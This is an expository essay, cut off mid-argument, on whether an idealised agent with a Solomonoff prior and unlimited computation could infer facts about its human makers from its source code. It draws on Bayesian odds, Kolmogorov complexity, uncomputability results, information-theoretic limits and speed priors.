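# Could an AI with an uncomputable prior and unlimited computation infer facts about the world from its own source code?

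## The question and the idealised agent behind it

People write the source code that defines an AI system, so the code may carry traces of them. A long-running thought experiment is about how much a sufficiently intelligent system could work out about its makers from the code alone. For example, could it tell that they walk on two legs, or that other AI projects exist? One way to make the question precise is to imagine giving the code to a reasoner with ideal inductive habits and no limits on time or memory, and to ask what it would conclude.

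An informal version of the argument came up in February 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, in a discussion of an AI that runs inside a closed virtual world with no hint that humans exist. One participant had given up on keeping such a system ignorant. The writer pointed out that even in a very simple world nothing like ours, the AI would still have its own source code, or could at least watch its own behaviour and think about it. The writer expected any AI to be a huge program containing plenty of information about how clever its authors are and how they think. The writer could not say how a machine would use that information, but could not rule out that it would. The comment ended with the claim that a sufficiently clever person who woke up in a room with nobody else there could work out how humans had evolved.

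Another participant doubted that the AI would have access to its code, and compared the assumption to supposing that a clever enough brain in a vat could work out its own anatomy by introspection. In the same reply, the participant asked whether "super-intelligent" now meant able to extrapolate just about anything from a very narrow range of data.

The doubt about access is easier to resolve, because an engineer can include the source file among the program's inputs. Without that step, the comparison with a brain is reasonable, since a brain thinks with neurons it doesn't perceive and a program can run for years without receiving its own text as input. The doubt about narrow data remains, and the example of the person in the room does little to answer it. Someone who wakes in an empty room can still examine their hands, teeth, navel and legs, and knows a language full of words for other people,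 while a source file contains only what its programmers put there.

The answer also depends on which file the AI examines. Most of a neural network's information about the world is in its weights, the numbers it acquires from its training data. A network trained on human writing has processed many thousands of references to human legs. The thought experiment concerns the program text without the weights, which makes the inference much harder.

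### Evidence, probability and proof

Suppose an agent reads its code and finds round decimal numbers all over it, a limit of 100 in one place and a timeout of 1,000 in another. This is some evidence that its makers count in tens. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the amount:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the agent looks at the data, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 that its makers count in tens rather than twelves, and that makers who count in tens are 20 times as likely to choose such numbers. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. If those are the only two possibilities, the probability of tens has gone from 20% to about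 83%. Evidence is often measured in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds, so a ratio of 20 is a little over four bits.

"Infer" can mean several things in a setting like this, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Inferring a fact from the code could mean proving it. The code could not then exist if the fact were false, so the likelihood ratio would be infinite. No fact about the makers' bodies or their society can be proved this way, because a run of coin tosses can produce any text of *n* bits with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, and a world in which the code came about like that has no makers. This probability is tiny for a program of any substantial size, but a proof would require it to be zero.

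Or the agent might give the fact a high probability, with posterior odds of 99 to 1 or some other threshold. This is probably what most people have in mind. But the posterior depends on the agent's prior as well as on the code. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of legs, and finds nothing in the code that bears on legs, finishes at 99 to 1. Its confidence may well be justified, but it came entirely from the prior.

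On the weakest reading, the code only has to shift the probability of a claim, which it does whenever the likelihood ratio differs from 1. Almost anything in a program will do that for almost any claim about its authors, though the shift may be tiny. Even a large shift can leave a claim improbable. For example, a likelihood ratio of 50 turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%.

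The first comment of 2010 moves from the weakest reading of the question to the middle one. The claim that a big program holds information about how its authors think is hard to deny. It means only that the code would shift the agent's probabilities. To infer how humans evolved, the agent would have to assign a high probability to a detailed story, which requires both strong evidence and prior odds that aren't hopelessly low.

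### Programs and their lengths

An agent that has seen only one file has no experience to base its prior odds on. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which he introduced in 1960, bases them on the lengths of programs.

A program is a finite list of instructions, which a computer stores as a string of bits. An instruction to print "01" half a million times is a very short program with a million digits of output. The reference machine is the universal computer, or programming language, used to measure a program's length. "Universal" means that it can imitate any other computer once it has read a suitable prefix, called an interpreter. The same task can take more bits in one language than in another, for example because only one has a built-in command for repetition, but the difference is limited. If an interpreter for language B takes 2,000 bits to write in language A, then adding those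 2,000 bits to any B program lets it run on A, however long the program is.

The description length of a string, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on the reference machine. A million digits of 010101… have a tiny description length. For a million coin tosses, it is almost certainly close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs are shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings of *n* bits can have a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Source code lies between these extremes. It compresses well because it follows a grammar and reuses its own names, but the compressed version must still record the choices that its programmers could have made differently.

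### The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior weights every program that could have produced the data by 2 to the minus its length. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, write it as a sum. For data *x* and a universal machine *U*,

λ<sub>U</sub>(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−l(p)</sup>, summed over all programs *p* whose output on *U* begins with *x*,

where *l(p)* is the length of *p* in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. A hypothesis that takes ten bits more to write than its rival therefore starts at odds of 1 to 1,024, and needs ten bits of evidence to draw level.

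Suppose, for example, that only three programs on a toy machine have outputs that begin 0101. A 3-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 5-bit program prints 0101 and then zeros, and a 6-bit program prints 0101 and then ones. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, which add up to 11/64. The 3-bit and 5-bit programs both continue with a 0, and their combined weight is 10/64, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 10/11, or about 91%. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any given data, including some that contain the data verbatim and print it.

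λ<sub>U</sub>(*x*) is also the probability that the machine's output begins with *x* when it is fed coin tosses instead of a program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from this random sampling of code and does not use description length. A common shorthand for the prior, 2 to the power of minus the description length, counts only the shortest program for each hypothesis. In the toy case, that would give 1/8 instead of 11/64.

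One reason to regard this as the ideal starting point is that Sunehag and Hutter derive it from four demands on a predictor's outward behaviour. The predictor must answer with a program that computes the predicted digits. Its choices must stay consistent as the rewards for a correct guess vary, which forces it to act as if it had probabilities. Before any data arrive, it may favour one program over another only because of length and the rewards at stake. Finally, if the rewards stay the same, data that agree with its chosen program must not make it switch to a different one. No three of these demands are enough to determine a complete procedure.

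The requirement about length depends on the code used to write things down. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A binary code that first separates vegetables from fruit uses one digit for the carrot and two for each fruit, which gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. A code with one letter for each object gives each object a probability of 1/3. Changing from the first code to the second raises the probability of finding a fruit from 1/2 to 2/3 without any new evidence about what is in the box.

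They also observe that when only the predicted digits count, the chosen program is a representation of the prediction and "not really a hypothesis". A predictor that reads half a source file and completes the other half without a mistake need not contain any hypothesis about who wrote it. To infer from the file whether its makers have legs, the agent has to treat programs as descriptions of whole worlds and look at who or what produced the file in each one. Solomonoff's method permits this reading, but good prediction doesn't guarantee that it will lead to true conclusions about the makers.

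The prior is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it, however much finite time and memory the program gets. The difficulty comes from programs that run without printing anything. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and print a 1 if it finds one. Its weight belongs in the sum for data that begin with 1 only if such a number exists, which would make Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 false. Running the program for a billion years without output would not settle whether the number exists. A proof can settle such questions for some programs, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Calculating the exact sum requires answers of that kind about all programs, so unlimited time does not by itself make the prior computable.

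### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back a percept, which includes a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and produce percepts as output. It discards the programs that disagree with its history so far and weights the rest using a Solomonoff-style prior, which favours shorter programs. It then follows the policy (a rule that maps any history to a next action) with the highest expected reward under those weights.

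Suppose an agent with two buttons has pressed left, right, left, right and received rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1. One short program that fits this history gives a reward whenever the agent presses right. Another gives a reward on every second press, whichever button is pressed. Pressing right on the fifth turn earns a reward under the first program and makes no difference under the second, so on these two hypotheses right is the better choice for that turn. AIXI makes this comparison across every program that fits its history, and looks more than one turn ahead.

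In an encyclopedia entry on AIXI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding anything more complicated. Running AIXI would require a high-level halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines which programs stop. A variant named AIXI-*tl* doesn't need the oracle because it considers only hypotheses shorter than a length *l* that finish computing within a time *t*. It still needs a vast but finite amount of computing power.

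Two features of AIXI fit poorly with the story of an AI that studies its own code. First, the definition treats the agent as separate from the environment it models, so it is unclear whether AIXI has any code of its own to find there. Second, AIXI is very compact. Yudkowsky introduces his entry as a recipe for a superintelligence from unlimited computing power and one page of Python code. That is much shorter than the huge program the writer of 2010 had in mind, and it leaves far less room for its programmers' habits.

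### The objection and the reply to it

Suppose AIXI is given the source code of another, more ordinary AI. The case that such an agent would not remain ignorant is much stronger now than it was in 2010. Yudkowsky estimates that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could solve. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate entire worlds, with physics, evolution and programmers, and in some of those worlds the programmers type exactly this file. AIXI can detect any regularity in the file, however faint, and work out any consequence of a hypothesis, however remote. So if the makers' anatomy can be inferred from the file, AIXI will infer it. Anyone who claims that no mind could do this has to identify a step that even a mind without limits could not take.

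That argument depends heavily on its "if". AIXI extracts whatever in the data bears on its hypotheses, but it can't extract information the data doesn't contain. If two-legged and six-legged makers were equally likely to write the same file, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent keeps its prior odds. Those odds might happen to be very good, in which case the agent would assign high probability to the objector's conclusion, but because of its prior and not the file. Yudkowsky's estimate concerns problems that somebody could solve with the information at hand, and the two sides of the 2010 exchange disagreed about whether inferring how many legs the makers had is such a problem.

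A more practical critic can grant all of this and ask why it matters, since nobody can build AIXI. Every real system, however intelligent, is a bounded agent, with limited time and memory. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes this objection to a similar puzzle, whether a superintelligence could discover the theory of gravity from three images of apples. It argues that even if the images suffice in some mathematical sense, far more technically follows from them than any reasoner could actually infer. In the discussion of *i dream of aixi*, a reader asked why people still bother with neural networks if AIXI is so great. The reply began by correcting the premise that AIXI is the optimal time-bounded AI. AIXI has no time bound, and its optimality is of little use to an engineer working with limited time.

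That doesn't necessarily make the ideal irrelevant. In *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, a character named Blaine uses the history of computer chess to defend analysing problems as if computation were unlimited. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing automaton then on tour had to conceal a human player, because no machine could play the game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play, given enough computation, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Unlike Poe, Shannon understood what a chess program has to do, even though a practical one was still decades away. By the same reasoning, someone who can't say what an unlimited reasoner would conclude from a source file has little basis for confident claims about a limited one.

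This seems right as a defence of asking the question, though the parallel with chess is looser than Blaine's use of it suggests. A search through every possible game of chess would finish after a finite, though enormous, number of steps, whereas no computer can finish the Solomonoff sum. The rules of chess also settle who has won, but nothing comparable settles which worlds the agent should consider when interpreting a source file, or how much weight to give each one before reading it.

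## Information in the data and the computation needed to extract it

An agent's prior and source file determine its prior odds and likelihood ratios, and calculating those values doesn't change them. So a contingent fact (one that could have been otherwise), such as the number of legs the agent's makers have, can affect the agent's conclusions only through the file or the prior.

A slow agent can seem to produce evidence by thinking. If it needs a year to work out the likelihood ratio of 20 in the example of makers who count in tens, its stated odds will stay at 1 to 4 for a year and then jump to 5 to 1 without any new data. The correct odds were 5 to 1 from the first day, because the file already contained all the evidence.

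*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives an example in which more thinking doesn't help. The writer says, "I have three siblings; the first is male and the second is female." According to the paper, no superintelligence, however brilliant, could tell the sex of the third. If all eight combinations were equally likely to begin with, the statement rules out six and leaves two equally likely, and further calculation can't change that. An agent that already believed 51% of births are boys would put the chance that the third is male at 51%, but the extra percentage point would come from its prior. More data could also help, such as family photographs on the writer's Facebook page.

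### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a general version of this point. The mutual information between *X* and *Y*, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the average number of bits by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The data processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, holds for any function *t*:

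*I*(*t*(*X*);*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

Here *X* could be the source file, *Y* a fact about the makers, and *t*(*X*) whatever the agent derives from the file. On average, nothing the agent derives can carry more information about that fact than the file does. For example, let *Y* be a fair coin toss and *X* a report of the result that is right nine times out of ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. However long an agent analyses the report, its output will carry at most that much. If the agent ignores the report and always writes "heads", its output carries no information about the toss.

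The inequality concerns averages over many possible files, whereas the agent has only one. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents a counterpart for individual strings, proved by Leonid Levin: no deterministic program can increase the information in one string about another by more than a constant. The constant allows for information contained in the program itself. For example, a program that prints an anatomy textbook whenever it receives a source file will output plenty of information about legs, but the textbook was already in the program. Random processing doesn't get around the limit either, and *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) compares such attempts to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

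Levin's result covers processing that a computer could carry out. The inequality for averages covers every function, including those no program can compute, so it also applies to the idealised agent. It implies that the agent cannot, on average, extract more information about the world than its source code contains, but a large source file could still contain a great deal of information about the people who wrote it.

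### What a closed system can work out

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) discusses a related limit. A closed deterministic system receives no input and makes no random choices, so its starting program determines everything it will ever contain, and it cannot raise its own description length. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10<sup>44</sup> organisms, stops after a preset number of generations, and prints the winner. The program that specifies the contest is also a description of the winner, even though the winner may look far more intricate than its ancestors. A few million random changes from outside would raise the description length sharply.

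This limit is slightly inexact, because describing a system's state after a certain number of steps also requires specifying that number, which takes about 40 bits for a trillion steps. But in Yudkowsky's contest, the program already contains the number of generations.

He was answering an argument that a sealed AI could never improve itself, because it couldn't increase its complexity without outside data. He replied that description length doesn't measure ability. Adding random bits to an AI increases its description length without making it better at mathematics, while a 400-bit program might generate a universe with a civilisation far more capable than ours. That civilisation still couldn't determine which of all the possible 100-state Turing machines eventually stop, but this would hardly limit it in practice.

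The limit is more serious for particular facts. Suppose that the agent's own program takes 10,000 bits and the source file compresses to a million bits. The agent can use this information to become an excellent physicist or programmer. But it can't write out the names of a million people in its makers' city, which might take 20 million bits, unless the file determines them. It could print every possible list of a million names, but picking out the correct one would require the missing bits. In a larger example from Yudkowsky, the laws of physics might fit into 500 bits and generate an entire universe, but specifying Earth alone would take far more because the description would also have to include Earth's location in that universe.

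### Why unlimited time is not enough

The agent's calculations have so far had unlimited time, but the Solomonoff prior requires more than that. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the natural way to approximate it, which is to run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2 to the power of minus the program's length for each one that finishes printing the data *x*. The total never falls, and it approaches the true value λ(*x*) from below.

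It is hard to know how close the estimate is to the true probability. Suppose that, of the toy machine's three programs that print 0101, the 3-bit and 5-bit programs print their first five digits within 20 steps, while the 6-bit program prints nothing for the first billion. After 20 steps the total is 10/64, and both programs found so far continue with a 0, so the estimated probability of a 0 is 100%. When the 6-bit program finally prints its digits, it continues with a 1, so the total rises to 11/64 and the estimate falls to 91%. Nothing at step 20 shows that this correction is coming, and on a universal machine Turing's result rules out any general test for one.

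Leike and Hutter also give a short proof that no cleverer method can avoid the problem. Suppose a program could calculate the prior. Then another program could use it to generate a sequence, printing 0 whenever the prior gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The prior gives each digit printed a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first *n* digits a probability of at most 2<sup>−n</sup>. But the program printing them has a fixed length, say 500 bits, so the prior must give every initial stretch of its output a probability of at least 2<sup>−500</sup>. The probability of the first 501 digits would then have to be both at most 2<sup>−501</sup> and at least 2<sup>−500</sup>, which is impossible.

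Different quantities are uncomputable to different degrees. A value is lower semicomputable if a program can produce lower bounds that converge to it. It is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to it, even if some are too high and others too low. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm". A user can stop it at any time and take the current answer, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

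| Quantity | Computability level |
|---|---|
| λ(*x*), the prior weight of the data | Lower semicomputable, but not computable |
| λ(*xy*)/λ(*x*), the probability that *y* comes next | Limit computable, but not lower semicomputable |
| λ rescaled so that the probabilities of the next digit add up to 1 | Limit computable, but not lower semicomputable |
| λ without the programs that print only a finite string | Not limit computable, at least on some universal machines |

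The rescaling in the third row is necessary because some programs print the data and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next digits add up to less than 1.

A halting oracle would remove the uncertainty for the first three rows. To find out whether λ(*x*) exceeds 1/2, the agent would write a program that adds up the weights as above and stops if the total passes 1/2, then ask the oracle whether the program stops. Each such question halves the remaining range, so ten questions locate the value to within 1/1,024. The last row needs a stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle.

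An approximation of the universal prior may not be good enough. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor can be close to the universal prior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of average difference, and still accumulate an error that grows almost exponentially with the description length of the true source. A source that takes 50 bits to describe has a weight of around 2<sup>−50</sup> in the prior, so an approximation can predict that source badly and barely raise the average difference. A world with particular programmers in it probably takes much more than 50 bits to describe.

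### What logical omniscience adds

The idealised agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so it does not need approximations. It would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true and what every program prints. It could list every bug in the source file and would know the exact probability of that file under each of its hypotheses.

These are all mathematical facts, which hold whatever the world is like, so knowing them can't show which world is the actual one. Yudkowsky points out that a closed system with unlimited memory can write out every sensory experience it could have within some number of steps, together with its own reactions. It can therefore learn, without observing anything, almost any mathematics that it could learn by looking at the stars. Looking at the real stars would also let it learn where in the universe it is.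 The list would include experiences of meeting two-legged makers and of meeting six-legged ones, but nothing in it would show which was going to happen.

Mathematics can still reveal contingent facts if they are already in the data. Suppose the source file contains a routine that draws a picture of the programmers' office, and the picture shows six people with two legs each. Working out what the routine draws is pure calculation, so a logically omniscient agent would know the result at once. The agent could learn about legs this way because somebody had put the picture into the file.

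### When the answer is in the data but out of reach

A bounded agent could easily run that drawing routine. If the programmers had encrypted the picture with a secret 256-bit key, the agent could not recover it, even though the data would still determine it. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. A machine that tested 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would need about 10<sup>59</sup> seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. An unlimited agent would try every key and recognise the right one, since almost every wrong key produces gibberish.

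The length of the key matters because a random key as long as the picture, used only once, would make every picture of that size a possible decryption. The unlimited agent would then be in the same position as with the third sibling.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives another example, the travelling salesman problem, in which a map and a list of cities determine the shortest round trip. There are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible routes through 20 cities and about 10<sup>372</sup> through 200. But the essay overstates the difficulty when it treats a couple of hundred cities as hopeless. Specialised solvers have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out most routes without examining them, so a problem that is intractable in general can still be manageable in the cases that come up in practice.

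Pseudorandom numbers give a cleaner example, because one can count the bits of both input and output. A short public program, the generator, turns a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. An agent receives the output and the generator, but not the seed.

An unlimited agent can easily distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. The generator has at most 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs, so the chance that a million coin tosses would match any of them is at most 2<sup>−999,744</sup>. If the agent finds a seed that fits, it can therefore rule out coin tosses. After 300 bits, the expected number of wrong seeds that still fit is about 2<sup>−44</sup>, so the agent almost certainly knows the seed and can calculate the other 999,700 bits. The description length of the whole string is at most that of the generator, plus 256 bits for the seed and a small overhead.

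By contrast, a bounded agent cannot distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, or predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, if the generator is secure. It might read 999,999 bits and still give a probability of 50% to the last bit being 1. A short description of the string exists, and a computer can quickly turn it into the full string, but finding that description is hard.

All this assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even if such functions exist, a particular source file may not hide facts in this way. Programmers usually write code for other people to read, and much of what it reveals about them, such as the language of its comments, is easy to see.

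### Information for a limited observer

Mutual information can't express the difference between the two agents. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the decrypted text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the observer into account. They specify a family *V* of predictors that the observer is able to use. *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest average number of bits of uncertainty about *Y* that any predictor in the family can achieve after seeing *X*, and *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) is the same without *X*. The V-information is the reduction:

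*I<sub>V</sub>*(*X*→*Y*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*|*X*)

Suppose a general tosses a fair coin to choose between attack and retreat, then sends the order in encrypted form. If *V* contains every possible function, the message carries one bit about the choice both before and after decryption. If *V* contains only predictors that can read ordinary language but can't decrypt, decrypting the message raises the information it carries from almost zero to one bit. Computation has then created usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. The inequality still holds for the unlimited observer, for whom V-information equals mutual information.

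V-information requires a choice of *Y* in advance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead measure how much structure of any kind a limited observer can learn from data. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the possible data and run within a time limit *T*. Among these, they take the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

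The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the first term is the "epiplexity" of the data and the second is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the patterns worth storing in a model, and the entropy measures what still looks random. A million coin tosses have an entropy of about a million bits and very low epiplexity, because the best program is a tiny one that gives every string the same probability.

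In the seed example, the ordinary entropy of the output is 256 bits, since the seed is the only source of uncertainty. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), the entropy of the output is almost its full length. For a million-bit output, the bound is about 999,998 bits. The epiplexity is close to constant, so these observers can learn almost no structure from the output. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so the figures for a 256-bit seed are only an illustration.

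Finzi and colleagues also report an experiment with cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which each cell repeatedly updates by a fixed rule based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so one could not tell from description length alone how much a limited observer could learn from each.

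Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of inferring makers from code. They hid some cells of a 32-cell starting row and asked a model to predict the row after four updates of rule 30. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which fits a strategy of testing every possible way to fill them in. A mystery novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while a reader has to work backwards from the clues. Similarly, programmers can write a source file without inferring anything about themselves, but an agent trying to reconstruct them from it may face a much harder calculation than any they did.

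The paper claims that computation can create information, but its measure of information, epiplexity, counts how much structure an observer can extract, regardless of what the structure is about. The claim therefore doesn't mean that thinking could replace data. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and no human games. Its networks ended up with megabytes of learned structure. The rules already determined which moves are good, and training made those consequences usable. But AlphaZero didn't learn who invented chess or when the queen got its modern moves, and more self-play would not have helped.

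### A prior that charges for time

The Solomonoff prior ignores how long its programs run. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed an alternative, as Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, explains. He later based it on the postulate, in *The New AI* (2003), that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time *t* should be at most inversely proportional to *t*. A variant by Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, has a particularly simple formula. It divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

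*S*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−l(p)</sup> / *t*(*p*,*x*), summed over all programs *p* that print *x*,

where *t*(*p*,*x*) is the number of steps that *p* takes to print *x*. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Compare a 100-bit program that runs for 2<sup>40</sup> steps, about a trillion, with a 120-bit program that prints the same data in 2<sup>10</sup> steps. The Solomonoff prior favours the shorter program by a factor of about a million. Under the speed prior, the faster one wins by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis that simulates a universe for 10<sup>100</sup> steps before it prints the source file would lose about 332 bits, which is a substantial charge but not necessarily a fatal one.

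Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both versions of the speed prior are computable. Filan and colleagues show that computing Schmidhuber's version takes at most exponential time, that computing theirs takes at most doubly exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time. They also prove that if some program generates a sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors a predictor based on either prior makes on it grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

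The speed prior penalises a hypothesis for the time its program takes to run, but not for the time an agent needs to find that program. In the seed example, suppose the generator is 10,000 bits long and produces its output in ten million steps. The correct hypothesis then has a penalty of about 10,256 bits for its length and another 23 for its running time, compared with roughly a million bits for a program that contains the output verbatim. The speed prior therefore assigns a much higher probability to the correct seed, but an agent without the seed would still have to search for it.

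Cryptography also limits how much a faster algorithm could help. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that, roughly speaking, the probabilities in time-bounded versions of Solomonoff's distribution can be calculated efficiently only if one-way functions do not exist. If they do not exist, any sequence that a time-bounded process generates is learnable. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that nobody yet knows whether one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers think they do, and if they are right, a short and fast program can produce data that no efficient learner will ever predict.

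## The argument from all the worlds that contain the code

An agent with no computational limits doesn't need an efficient way to find the right program, because it already knows what every program prints. It could try to learn about its makers directly by going through all the programs that describe worlds, picking out the worlds in which somebody writes exactly the source file it is reading, and looking at who wrote it.

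In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A short program generates the actual world, makers included.
2. The agent can run every candidate world.
3. It keeps the worlds that contain its source code and weights them by simplicity.
4. Most of the surviving weight belongs to worlds in which the fact in question is true.

So the agent gives that fact a high probability.

The reasoning is valid. The agent's probability for a fact is the share of the surviving weight that is on worlds where the fact holds, so premise 4 comes very close to stating the conclusion. The rest of the argument is meant to make that premise believable. If the actual world is simple, it starts with a lot of weight, and an agent that can run it will find the code there.

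### How short a program for the world could be

Known physics seems surprisingly compact. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates that the equations of particle physics and gravity fit on one line, and that the twenty or so constants they need bring this to a page. Defining the symbols takes another page, and the underlying mathematics takes a third page. A working simulation in the programming language C might take ten pages, or about 20,000 characters (160,000 bits). He conjectures that the shortest program is perhaps a tenth as long (16,000 bits), and calls these figures a quick rule-of-thumb guess. Yudkowsky's figure for the laws of physics was much lower, at 500 bits.

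Laws alone don't determine where the planets are or who lives on them. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that these details may add almost nothing to the description of the whole. He assumes that the universe began in a simple, symmetrical state and that the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of motion in quantum mechanics, always holds. Under quantum mechanics, the beginning could not have been perfectly uniform, so the early universe was in a superposition (several states at once) of many slightly different arrangements of matter. Gravity then amplified the differences, producing a superposition of very different worlds, including one where the Earth forms here and one where it forms a metre further north. A short program can describe all these worlds together, although describing any one of them would take an enormous amount of information.

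This is the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Tegmark says his argument fails without it. If a measurement instead selects one result at random, each measurement of a particle's spin adds one bit to the description of the universe.

A reply to Tegmark, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, objects that the real issue is whether science deals with the information in the whole or only with the apparent information in one branch. An agent that wants to know about its makers needs the information in its branch, because the makers may have two legs in one branch and not exist in another. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) argues more generally that in a quantum universe, almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are probably about our location in a branching reality. So a short program may well describe all the branches taken together,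 but it would let the agent infer only physics, not facts about its makers.

### Why containing the code is not enough

By stipulation, the agent can run every candidate world, or at least every one that has a program, even if the simulation takes 10<sup>100</sup> steps. But if it keeps every world that contains its code, it will also keep some very uninteresting worlds that contain its code only because they contain everything.

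Hutter's example is the sequence of whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, written as one long string. A tiny program can print it. Every finite string that begins with a 1 is one of the numbers on the list, and strings that begin with a 0 appear inside longer numbers. So the sequence contains the agent's source code, every other source file, and a complete biography of its makers for each number of legs they might have. If a world only had to contain the agent's code to remain a candidate, this sequence would qualify, and it would outweigh any realistic physics because its program is so short.

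The Solomonoff prior is stricter than that. It counts only programs whose output begins with the data, so a world program needs an additional part, the locator, that finds the code in the world and prints it. In Hutter's sequence, the locator for the string 10110101 could be "the 181st number", but 181 in binary is 10110101. The locator has to contain the whole string, so using the sequence doesn't shorten the string's description. Hutter calls this kind of theory "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything". He proposes judging theories by the combined length of their initial conditions, their laws and the location of the observer.

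The prior depends only on the total length, so the division into world and locator is only a convenience. A program might use some of the same bits both to describe the world and to locate the code in it. *Summary of UDASSA* outlines a theory that applies the same prior to single moments of an observer's experience, and that theory also uses the total description length. If a world contains several copies of the code, each copy has its own locator and the weights add up. For example, 1,024 copies that are equally hard to find give the world 1,024 times the weight that one copy would, which has the same effect as shortening the description by ten bits.

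Hutter also offers a reason to weight worlds by simplicity. Suppose that all programs of up to 100 bits are equally likely. Adding unread bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it does, so a 50-bit program has about 2<sup>50</sup> longer versions within the limit, while a 60-bit program has only about 2<sup>40</sup>. The shorter program's output is therefore about 1,000 times as likely, without any explicit preference for short programs. This argument assumes that our universe is a random draw from all the computable ones, and its results depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

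### When a world model pays for itself

A program doesn't need to model a world to print the code. Let *L*<sub>0</sub> be the length of the shortest description of the code that uses no model of its makers' world. A file compressor produces descriptions of this kind. Let *K*(*W*) be the length of the world program, and *c* the number of bits the locator needs to pick the code out of that world.

The bare description has a weight of 2<sup>−*L*<sub>0</sub></sup>. The world program and its locator together have a weight of 2<sup>−(*K*(*W*) + *c*)</sup>. Dividing the world's weight by the weight of the bare description gives the odds in favour of the world:

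odds = 2<sup>*L*<sub>0</sub> − *K*(*W*) − *c*</sup>

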